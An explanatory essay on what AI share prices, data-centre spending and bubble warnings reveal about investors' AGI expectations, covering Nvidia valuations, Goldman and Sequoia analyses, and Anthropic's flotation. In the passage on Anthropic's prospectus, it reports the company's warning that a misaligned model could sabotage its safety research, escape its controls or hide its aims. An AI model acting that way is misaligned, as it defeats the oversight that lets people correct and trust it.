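# Whether AI investors' valuations and spending doubts reveal AGI expectations

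## How a share price or an investment could reveal a belief about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people are paid for, though definitions vary. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors have put trillions of dollars into the companies that build AI and their suppliers. Much of the money has gone into data centres, especially those of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing operations, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Economists, forecasters and investors have tried to infer from these sums whether those spending the money expect AGI.

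Commentators disagree about what markets and spending reveal about AGI expectations. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, explained on Big Technology Podcast in 2026 why the pursuit of AGI drives companies to keep spending. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from low interest rates on very long-term government debt that either AGI is decades away or markets are badly wrong about it. Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, wrote in a review of 2025 that technology shares were in the early stages of a bubble, according to Futurism's *Bull Party*. In a bubble, prices are well above what assets' likely future payments justify, so if Dalio is right, high prices are poor evidence of any considered view about AGI.

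One price movement can easily support opposite readings about AGI. Over a holiday weekend in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. Nvidia's shares fell 2% when trading resumed. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that traders either did not believe Huang or had already counted AGI in the price. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that traders sell Nvidia shares when they want cash to buy something else, and that day they were buying shares in CoreWeave, which rose 15%. CoreWeave is a data-centre company with close ties to OpenAI. It was also unclear what believing Huang would have meant, because in March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, which is a different test from doing most paid mental work.

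### Why people look to investors

A revealed belief is one that an observer infers from what someone pays or does rather than what they say. Its appeal is that people who put their savings into AI shares because they expect AGI by 2030 lose money if they are wrong, while a forecaster who makes the same prediction risks only their reputation. Some forecasters even gain from the prediction itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

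The efficient-market idea extends this from one investor to all investors. According to Econlib, a share is worth the present value of the cash its owner can expect, or what that future cash is worth today. Traders who notice that the price is too high or too low can profit from the difference, and their trades push the price towards that value. The price should then reflect what the best-informed traders know, even if most people have never thought about the matter.

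An early essay, *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, applied this reasoning to AGI after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It considered a hypothetical 10% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. World output was then about $107 trillion a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. A developer that captured only 5% of that would be far larger than any existing company, so even a modest chance of success should have raised its share price sharply. But during the match, shares in Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, rose about 4%, while the technology-heavy NASDAQ index rose 2%. The essay concluded that investors confidently rejected the idea of superintelligence soon.

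Flat prices were some evidence that investors gave AGI little weight, because the essay's scenario should have moved them. AI shares have since soared, but this is much weaker evidence that investors now give AGI much weight, since a very profitable technology that falls far short of AGI would also produce high prices.

The efficient-market idea has limits when applied to AGI. Readers who commented on the essay doubted that many traders had studied the arguments about AGI, and pointed out that professionals who invest other people's money tend to rely on historical data and avoid events without precedent. A bet on something ten years off also ties up capital, and the fund manager has to explain any losses to clients every quarter in the meantime. If the bet pays off only after AI has killed everyone or made everyone rich, the winnings are of little use.

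A market price comes from trades between investors who disagree, so it need not match what any of them believes. In September 2026, The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI's Price Tag* described a widening divide between the two over what AI is worth.

Capex reveals a different kind of belief, because managers decide on it and the money belongs to their shareholders. Some economists read it as a sign of high expectations. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' AI spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high economic growth ahead, though with wide uncertainty. But a manager who merely fears losing customers to a rival with more computing power also has reason to build, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from an expectation of high growth.

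### One price, several unknowns

The simplest formula for the present value of a share is

price = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which investors mark down future payments. It equals the interest they could earn on a safe bond, plus something extra for risk. The formula assumes that the cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, and that this rate is below the discount rate. If a share will pay its owner $5 next year, the discount rate is 8% and the growth rate is 3%, the price is 5 / (0.08 − 0.03), or $100.

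Suppose the price then doubles to $200. Investors may now expect a first payment of $10. They may still expect a first payment of $5, but with payments growing at 5.5% a year. Or their expectations about the company may not have changed, and the discount rate may have fallen to 5.5%. Each of these changes gives a price of exactly $200, so an observer who sees only the price cannot tell which has happened.

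The cash flow itself depends on both how much profit AI generates and how much of that profit this company keeps. The company would earn $10 billion from either a tenth of a $100 billion profit pool or a hundredth of a $1 trillion pool. An investor who expects a useful office tool with one dominant seller could therefore pay the same for a share as an investor who expects AGI and fierce competition.

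AGI makes a share price harder to interpret because it would probably change the discount rate too. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the 2023 argument about interest rates, told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add roughly a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. Suppose investors come to expect five points more growth, and the company in the example grows along with the economy. The discount rate and the company's growth rate both rise by five points, so the price is 5 / (0.13 − 0.08), which is still $100, even though investors now expect growth that no rich country has sustained. If the discount rate rose by seven points instead of five, the price would fall to about $71.

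*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, gives this as one of four reasons not to use share prices as a guide to AGI. The other three concern what shareholders would receive. Shares would be worth nothing if AI escaped human control and destroyed everything. Even if it didn't, a government might seize the profits or a developer might agree to cap them. And the first company to build AGI may not be publicly traded, so share indexes would not reflect its prospects. This last problem has shrunk since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. But the risk of AI destroying everything has not shrunk, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's filing warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

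Chow and colleagues call it "futile" to forecast AI timelines from stock prices, which may be too strong. One commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* suggested comparing chipmakers' shares with shares in general. A rise in interest rates weighs on both, so if chipmakers still outperform, investors probably expect chipmakers' profits in particular to grow. This is a fair answer to the discount-rate problem, but it doesn't show whether those profits would come from AGI or from widespread use of chatbots. As another commenter pointed out, nobody knows what Nvidia's share price would be if investors ruled out AGI, so there is no baseline to compare with the actual price.

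People may also buy AI shares because they fear AGI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter, because the gains go to owners of private AI companies. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper to a specification. In the model, publicly traded AI shares pay off when the household is poorer, so they work as insurance and people will pay a premium for them. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening in each period, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly double that of other shares. A large premium can therefore reflect a small probability. The size of the premium depends on how severe the leap is assumed to be, and a higher risk of extinction reduces it because investors who die can't use the payout.

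An analyst's judgment that an AI share is too expensive is also ambiguous. The price may be wrong, or, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out, the analyst's model may have left out opportunities for growth or misjudged the risk.

### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

Economists who study market beliefs mostly avoid the term AGI and ask about transformative AI, which Andrews and Farboodi define as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, including by threatening human survival. They contrast belief in such AI with belief in "profit opportunities" that may never turn into widespread or lasting prosperity. The evidence has to distinguish between two similar hypotheses. Under the AGI hypothesis, investors give real weight to AI that replaces most mental work or multiplies the rate of economic growth. Under the ordinary-technology hypothesis, they expect something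 on the scale of cloud computing or the internet, which would be very large and very profitable for some but compatible with an economy much like the present one.

| | AGI hypothesis | Ordinary-technology hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Probably high, but higher interest rates, expropriation or catastrophe could hold them down | High, in line with forecasts of sales and profits over the next several years |
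| Other shares | Heavy losses for businesses that live off office work or office workers' spending; large gains for owners of whatever stays scarce | Modest gains from cheaper tools; losses mainly among direct competitors |
| Long-term real interest rates | Up by several percentage points | Up by a fraction of a point, plus some effect from borrowing to build data centres |

The AI shares that get the most attention are the least useful for telling the two hypotheses apart, because their prices could be high under either. Other shares are more informative. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the market dipped in February 2026 partly because of a fictional scenario published by Citrini Research, a little-known firm. In the scenario, set in 2028, highly capable AI agents replace vast numbers of white-collar workers and consumer spending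 collapses. Traders who sold because of it were giving at least some weight to AI of the kind in the AGI hypothesis, or expected other traders to.

The predictions differ most for interest rates. Halperin helped to run a survey in which most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. By his rule of thumb, that would raise real rates by half a point. Growth of 10% a year, which some heads of AI companies have talked about, would put real rates near 10%. Fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people who doubt they have a future see less point in saving for it, an argument summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). But people who expect AI to take their jobs, or who feel less sure of their future income, may save more, which would lower rates.

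Company documents do not show whether investors expect AGI either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the core of the business plan is AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. An investor could have bought the shares based on either description.

### Will AGI come, will the spending pay, and who keeps the profit?

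An investor can answer each of these questions differently, but people arguing about the boom often treat them as one. They then take a purchase or a warning that bears on one question as evidence about another.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AGI but still thinks that spending on it could be ruinous. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave roughly even odds that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and at least 95% within ten. When Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying every chip it could get, Amodei answered that he was much less sure how soon customers would pay. A company has to order its computing power a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so the same pace would bring it to $1 trillion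 by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Sales arriving a year late would therefore be enough to bankrupt the company even if it were right about the technology.

Patel remarked that such caution would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this and predicted trillions in revenue before 2030. An outsider who saw only Anthropic's orders could easily have drawn Patel's conclusion, which is a serious problem for anyone who infers beliefs from capital spending.

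In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) held the opposite combination of views, expecting AGI no earlier than the 2030s but also expecting AI use to keep growing and some start-ups to reach $1 billion in revenue.

Halperin thinks competition could limit the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving them like the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, which earn money but far less than Google or Apple. Amodei expects higher profits because he thinks a handful of firms with differentiated products will not compete their margins down to zero. But he concedes that if AI cures diseases, much of the benefit will go to patients and some of the revenue to drug companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, told clients that nobody knows who the long-term winners will be, yet as recently as October 2025 share prices had implied that almost every technology company would be one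 of them.

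## What the share prices of Nvidia, the hyperscalers and AI laboratories imply

Nvidia is the easiest large company to start with because nearly all its revenue comes from AI hardware. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue. To find out what investors expect from such a company, analysts use reverse discounted cash flow, which works back from the share price to the future profits that would justify it.

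### From a share price to a chip market

*Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of slides from New York University's Stern School of Business, applies the method to Nvidia at its autumn 2025 value of $5 trillion. The slides assume that investors want a return of 9% a year and that Nvidia will grow by 4% a year in the long run, in line with the economy. Under the present-value formula, next year's cash must be 5% of $5 trillion, or $250 billion, which is about $240 billion at this year's level. Nvidia has to reinvest about 6% of its profit to grow, so its profit must be $256 billion. It was keeping 53 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, so it would need revenue of about $483 billion. If Nvidia takes five years to get there, the required revenue rises to $678 billion, because investors want a return for the years they wait.

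Only the $5 trillion comes from the market. The analyst chooses or estimates everything else.

Todd (2024) extended this reasoning from Nvidia to its customers in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, posted in May 2024 on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Todd compared Nvidia with other companies and assumed it was about as risky, so the discount rate largely cancelled out. On that basis, Nvidia's share price implied that the AI chip market would pass $180 billion a year and then grow at an average pace, reaching about $200 billion by 2027.

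Other hardware and electricity add about 80% to the cost of the chips, and the software company that rents them spends at least another 40% on labour. So $200 billion of chips requires about $500 billion a year in AI software revenue to break even, or $800 billion for a normal profit. Todd thought customers would pay that much only if they valued the software at several trillion dollars. Those sums were high compared with AI revenue at the time, but low for anyone who expected AI to start automating a large share of jobs before 2030. Todd concluded that investors were not expecting an intelligence explosion.

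Readers objected that the price was merely consistent with this scenario. One pointed out that the same price fits $180 billion of sales in 2027 or in 2035. Another said that it reflects the views of the last buyer and seller rather than the average investor. Todd conceded that he had extrapolated the timing from Nvidia's past growth of about 35% a year. But he argued that errors about margins would mostly make the estimate too low, since Nvidia's margins were already very high and, if they fell, it would have to sell even more to justify the price.

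A forecaster later converted Nvidia's share price into a number of chips. For 2027, the forecaster took analysts' forecast of $250 billion in sales, counted the 92% that came from graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models), and divided by $18,000 a chip. Dividing again by Nvidia's 80% market share gave about 16 million chips a year from all makers. Analysts' forecasts ended soon after that, so for later years the forecaster had to find growth rates that would justify the share price. The resulting range was 15 million to 250 million chips a year for 2030, and 30 million to 30 billion (more than three for every person alive) for 2035.

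The range is so wide because very different levels of chip sales could justify the same share price. If Nvidia keeps 90% of the market and its high margins, it would need to sell relatively few chips. The world would have to buy vastly more chips if rivals cut Nvidia's share to 20% and its margins to those of a commodity producer. The forecaster came to doubt that share prices can yield forecasts this concrete.

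Nvidia's latest results support that doubt. Its data-centre revenue now runs at about $430 billion a year, more than twice Todd's figure for the whole market. Its total revenue runs at $463 billion a year, while analysts had expected $250 billion for 2027. On Todd's ratios, customers who kept buying at this pace would eventually need about $1.1 trillion a year in software revenue to break even. Todd's estimate was a lower bound, so the outcome does not refute it. But both calculations fell far short of Nvidia's sales only two or three years ahead, which is a reason to doubt that they can reveal investors' beliefs about the 2030s.

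### Half the price on twice the revenue

In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia's share price fell while its business grew. Quarterly revenue was up 103% on a year earlier and earnings were $2.70 a share. Yet Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, reported that the shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November and that the company had lost about $2.7 trillion in value since its October peak. With roughly 24 billion shares, that loss implies a peak price of about $240.

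Nvidia's shares have since been volatile. They closed at $154.57 at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026), and at about $139 on 4 December, based on figures in Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026).

The table below holds earnings at $10.80 a share, four times the latest quarter, so that only the price changes. It treats all earnings as cash and uses a discount rate of 10%. The last column shows the perpetual growth rate that would justify each price.

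| Date in 2026 | Share price | Price-earnings ratio | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October peak | about $240 | 22.2 | 5.5% |
| 20 November | $125.53 | 11.6 | 1.4% |
| Start of December | $154.57 | 14.3 | 3.0% |
| 4 December | about $139 | 12.9 | 2.2% |

The implied growth rates depend heavily on the assumptions. A discount rate of 12% would add two percentage points to each of them. Counting only the $28.1 billion that Nvidia paid out in dividends and share purchases, rather than the quarter's full $65.3 billion profit, would raise the November figure from 1.4% to 6.3%. Professional models differ even more. The Information reported that UBS HOLT, a valuation model run by the bank UBS, valued Nvidia at $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion.

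Even so, the November price was low by most standards. Under the Stern formula, revenue of only about $294 billion would justify it, which is more than a third below Nvidia's current revenue. Axios' *What we learned from Nvidia's big day* (2026) reported that in August the company forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next fiscal year, when analysts expected 45%. According to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, that meant revenue of close to $700 billion. If Nvidia reached that figure and kept its current margin, it would earn about $16 a share. With a 10% discount rate, a price of $125.53 would make sense only if earnings shrank by about 3% a year after that. Investors must have doubted the forecast, expected the boom in chip sales to fade, or wanted a much higher return for holding the shares.

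Investors had a reason to want a higher return. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounts. The inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges.

Nvidia later reinstated Huang, but on 4 December it said it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report, and its shares fell 7.8% that day. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) quoted the company's admission that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch that the weaknesses had apparently not led to any misstated results (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026).

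None of this concerns AGI, though the wider worries about AI are more relevant to it. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) linked a sharp fall in the Nasdaq that week to doubts about whether the money and debt behind the AI build-out would pay off. *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026) attributed some of December's selling to reports that OpenAI had missed its own revenue targets. Slow sales at OpenAI might lead an investor to expect AGI to arrive later, but they might equally mean that customers are slow to pay for a technology that is improving on schedule.

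The rebound is also hard to explain by beliefs about AGI. *Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026) reported that by late November the shares had at one point risen almost 38% from a low of $124.50, adding more than $1 trillion in market value. Dow Jones noted a brief rally after Huang's return. It is hard to think of anything investors learned about AGI in those few days that would justify such a swing.

### A modest certainty or a small chance of a vast gain

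Reverse discounted cash flow produces one path of future profits, but a share price can be an average over very different futures. Ignoring any extra return for risk, a share that will certainly be worth 100 has the same price as one with a 95% chance of being worth 50 and a 5% chance of being worth 1,050, because 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,050 = 100. Buyers of the second share think AI will probably disappoint, yet more than half of what they pay is for the 5% chance that the share will be worth 1,050. If Nvidia's price is this kind of average, the revenue and chip forecasts above describe a future that no investor expects.

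Option prices can help to tell these cases apart. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a fixed date. In 2024, when Nvidia's shares traded at about $124, a call option to buy at $275 until December 2026 cost $15, and one at $280 cost $14.50. A trader who bought the first and sold the second paid 50 cents, and would collect $5 if the shares finished above $280. Traders therefore put the chance of the shares finishing above $280 at roughly 10%. In early December 2026, two weeks before the options expire, the shares stood at about half that price. Options like these cover only two or three years, though, and their prices indicate how likely a very high share price is, but not what would cause it.

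### Goldman's sum and the hyperscalers

Another approach is to ask whether the economy could produce enough profit to justify the combined value of the whole sector. Analysts at Goldman Sachs did this in November 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). They calculated that companies involved in the AI boom had gained more than $19 trillion in value since the launch of ChatGPT. They compared this with the present value of the extra income that generative AI would bring to owners of capital in the United States. Their baseline estimate of that income was $8 trillion, within a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion.

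The analysis drew on estimates that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, leaving output and company earnings about 15% higher. That would be a very large effect for a single technology, but AI able to do most paid mental work would presumably add far more. So the top of Goldman's range is large enough to account for the entire rise in share values without AGI. Goldman's baseline leaves $11 trillion of the rise unexplained. Investors may have overpaid, some of the gain may have had nothing to do with AI, or investors may have given weight to outcomes beyond Goldman's range.

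Goldman's analysts suspected that investors were overpaying to some extent. Investors may project rapid growth for every likely winner, even though the winners cannot all take the same profits, and may treat early profits as permanent even though competition will erode them. The Stern slides contain a similar criticism about large language model developers, which investors then valued at $1.5 trillion or more on combined revenue of under $100 billion.

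Some of the $19 trillion belongs to the hyperscalers, whose share prices are a weaker guide to AI expectations than Nvidia's because investors are also paying for search, advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing. If AI accounted for $1 trillion of a $4 trillion company and investors doubled their estimate of AI's value, the share price would rise by 25%, and a bad year for advertising could hide much of that. A hyperscaler's price-earnings ratio is a weak guide for the same reason, since most of the earnings come from the older businesses. Goldman's analysts thought the gains of chipmakers and private AI laboratories were easier to attribute to AI alone, and those gains already exceeded the $8 trillion baseline.

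The hyperscalers also own parts of the laboratories. According to PitchBook (2026), Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest commercial partners. Their share prices can therefore rise because Anthropic's value has risen, even if their own businesses have not changed.

### Why belief in AGI can lower AI shares or inflate them

Halperin told Roytburg that stocks "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". He suggested that fear of extinction or cyberattacks could drive investors from shares into government bonds and gold, on top of the effects of competition, higher discount rates, catastrophe and state seizure.

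Because of these possibilities, a share price could barely reflect investors' belief in AGI. Suppose an AI share is worth 100 if AGI never arrives, and investors put the chance of AGI at 20%. If AGI does arrive, there is a 25% chance that catastrophe or seizure makes the share worthless, a 50% chance that competition and higher discount rates cut its value to 50, and a 25% chance that its value rises to 400. The average value with AGI is 125, so the share trades at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 125 = 105, only 5% more than if investors ruled out AGI.

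The insurance motive that Chen models distorts prices in the opposite direction. After the leap in AI, each dollar matters about three times as much to the poorer household. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. With a 0.1% yearly chance of the leap, AI shares trade at 10.4 times their dividends and other shares at 9.8 times. At 0.5%, the multiples are 15.5 and 11.1, and at 1% they are 26.5 and 13.3.

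These numbers are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the leap multiplies output tenfold but halves the household's consumption, the insurance becomes so valuable that the model has no finite price for AI shares. The real-world comparison is also loose. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen concedes that part of this gap reflects higher earnings. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and together with Halperin's objections it means that we can't convert share prices, high or low, into a probability of AGI.

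The premium in Chen's model exists because the public cannot buy shares in the private companies that would gain most, so it should shrink when those companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic's flotation opened one such company to public investors, and Nvidia's shares plunged in the same week. But the accounting inquiry was also in the news, so there is no way to isolate the flotation's effect.

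### Anthropic's flotation

Until Anthropic went public in November 2026, anyone who wanted to infer beliefs about AGI from public share prices had to use chipmakers, hyperscalers or mixed businesses. SpaceX, for example, which filed to go public in May (Michigan Public, 2026), combines AI with rockets. Investors valued Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*).

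According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Buyers were paying about 26 times that annual figure, while Nvidia's price on 20 November was less than 7 times its revenue. If enthusiasm about AGI were the main reason for AI share prices, investors would probably not favour the laboratory so heavily over the company that sells it computing power. Anthropic's faster growth and Nvidia's troubles explain the gap more easily.

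Investors who buy into Anthropic at $1.75 trillion and want a return of 10% a year need it to be worth about $2.8 trillion in five years, assuming it pays out nothing until then. If it then grows by 4% a year and eventually keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, that value requires roughly $170 billion a year in profit and $560 billion in revenue. Revenue would have to grow by about 53% a year, and it rose 45% in the third quarter alone. An investor could pay this price while expecting Anthropic to become somewhat larger than Nvidia is now, in an economy that otherwise looks much like today's.

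Anthropic is offering investors a more ambitious plan, which centers on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. It has committed to about $800 billion of computing. Nolan reported that Anthropic also describes in its prospectus how the plan could go wrong. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work or escape the company's controls. The models are getting better at hiding their aims, and Anthropic warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

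Even if the plan succeeds, shareholders may not receive all the profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Even an investor certain that Anthropic would build AGI would have to guess how much of the gain its directors would pass on to shareholders.

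## Doubts about the spending: Cahn, Covello and the bubble warnings

Anyone who pays for an AI data centre is counting on revenue that mostly hasn't arrived yet. Since September 2023, David Cahn of Sequoia has been estimating how much revenue that is, and arguments about whether the spending can pay off usually start from his figure.

### Cahn's sum

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) starts with Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue. He doubles it because chips account for only about half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going on buildings, power and other equipment. He doubles it again to leave the cloud company and the company selling the AI product a combined margin of 50%.

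The table shows his four published figures and the Nvidia revenue forecast that each one implies. The last row applies the same calculation to Nvidia's actual revenue in its latest quarter.

| Date | Nvidia's data-centre revenue, annual rate | Revenue needed from customers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
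| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $430 billion | $1.72 trillion |

Cahn himself uses the forecast for Nvidia's final quarter, which would give a slightly higher result. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in that quarter, which has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Removing the extra week and keeping data centres at their current 93% of revenue gives about $1.8 trillion.

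The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's worth of data centres must earn over their whole working lives, not the revenue that AI must earn every year. If the data centres last four years, they must earn $375 billion a year. Cahn's other headline number, $3 trillion, is the lifetime revenue required from everything built since ChatGPT, and is roughly the sum of his four figures.

His earlier posts made the confusion easy. In Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, from June 2024, he credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each in new AI revenue a year, and several other companies with $5 billion each. He called the shortfall a "$500B hole", but that figure compares one year's revenue with the revenue needed over the data centres' lifetime. The comparison makes sense only if companies keep building at the same pace, because each year then adds another batch of data centres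 to pay for, and annual revenue eventually has to match the full figure.

Actual revenue is far lower. Anthropic's was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune in December. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so the combined total of $117 billion is approximate. Cahn's four figures, spread over four years, come to about $785 billion a year, nearly seven times that total.

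But revenue is catching up. In June 2024, Cahn's figure was about 175 times the revenue of OpenAI, which earned $3.4 billion a year, most of the industry's AI revenue. The October 2026 figure is about 15 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cahn now thinks AI coding offers a clearer path to paying for the data centres than there was when he began.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

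The amount customers would have to pay depends heavily on how long the chips last. On the October figures, it would be about $430 billion a year if the equipment lasted four years and $287 billion if it lasted six. Cahn argued in 2024 that buyers were too optimistic about the chips' working life. Nvidia's next chip would offer 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing and make older chips less valuable. But buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so using a single lifetime for the whole data centre is too crude.

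The margin matters as much. The data centres behind the October figure cost about $860 billion. A 30% margin would reduce the required revenue from $1.72 trillion to $1.23 trillion, and $860 billion would only cover the cost. Cahn expects competition to push down the price of computing, because one company's rented chips are much like another's. That would make the revenue target easier to reach but leave less profit for investors.

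Cahn starts from Nvidia's sales, so he leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves. He also expects rising memory prices to make his estimate too low. As a check, he doubles the hyperscalers' capex, which includes their self-designed chips, and again gets about $1.5 trillion. But some of that capex is not for AI. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts the AI share at about 75%, which would lower the result to about $1.1 trillion.

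Other evidence suggests that the chips are worth their cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that at current rental prices an AI data centre pays for itself in about a year. But many of the renters are AI companies spending their investors' money, so high rents do not prove that final customers will pay enough. Some benefits never appear as AI revenue. In 2024 a hyperscaler's finance chief told fund managers at Goldman Sachs that its chips were already paying off by improving recommendations, so that people stayed on its platforms longer and saw more advertisements.

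### One firm, two views of AGI

Cahn's calculation contains no assumption about AGI. Customers could spend $1.7 trillion either on AI that replaces most office workers or on very good coding tools.

Cahn has given his views on AGI separately. In June 2024 he described a "delusion" that had spread from Silicon Valley that everyone would get rich quickly, because "AGI is coming tomorrow" and graphics chips were the only thing worth stockpiling. In December 2025 he put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, following what he saw as a new consensus in Silicon Valley, where people had been pushing back their forecasts since June. He thought the main risk was that the hyperscalers' new data centres would be outdated by the time AGI arrived.

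A month later, his Sequoia colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declared that "AGI is here, now". *2026: This is AGI* defined it as "the ability to figure things out" and gave the example of an AI agent that took 31 minutes to find a promising candidate for a job. Grady and Huang extrapolated from past progress that by 2028 agents would reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day, and by 2034 tasks that take a year. Cahn did not define AGI. If he meant something closer to the later stages of that forecast, he and his colleagues may disagree mostly about what the term means.

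An outsider could not tell from a Sequoia investment alone whether the person behind it thought AGI had arrived or was at least four years away. Grady and Huang might back a start-up that sells AI agents because they think agents now work. Cahn might back the same start-up even if he thinks the hyperscalers are overspending, because too many data centres would make computing cheap. In Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, he called the infrastructure companies' willingness to bear the risk "effectively a subsidy" for start-ups.

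### Goldman's argument with itself

In 2024, Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs' head of global equity research, went further than Cahn by doubting the technology as well as the returns. Goldman published his case alongside several replies in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024).

Covello expected AI infrastructure to cost more than $1 trillion over several years, and asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. He argued that the internet had been cheaper than what it replaced from the start, since Amazon could sell books without paying for shops, whereas AI was replacing low-wage work with very expensive technology. Goldman had found that AI updated the historical data in its company models faster than analysts did, but at six times the cost. Covello doubted that costs would fall far enough, because Nvidia had no serious rival to force its prices down. He also doubted that models trained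 on past data would ever match people at spotting outliers and nuance. Even if AI made a company more efficient, he expected its competitors to buy the same tools and the gain to disappear in lower prices.

Kash Rangan, who covered software companies at Goldman, answered the point about cost with the example of a Sun Microsystems server that sold for $64,000 in 1997. Within three years, he said, companies could buy the same capabilities for a fiftieth of the price. His colleague Eric Sheridan noted that cloud companies were spending just over 30% of their cloud revenue on capex, and that the technology industry's spending was in line with earlier investment cycles. Both admitted that AI still lacked an application popular enough to justify the investment.

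The economists disagreed about how much work AI would take over. Daron Acemoglu of MIT started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour savings of 27% on each, and allowing for harder tasks, he calculated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.5% and GDP by 0.9% over the whole decade. Joseph Briggs of Goldman expected AI eventually to automate 25% of all tasks. He also counted what displaced workers would produce in new jobs and the value of new kinds of work, and arrived at 9% for productivity and 6.1% for GDP.

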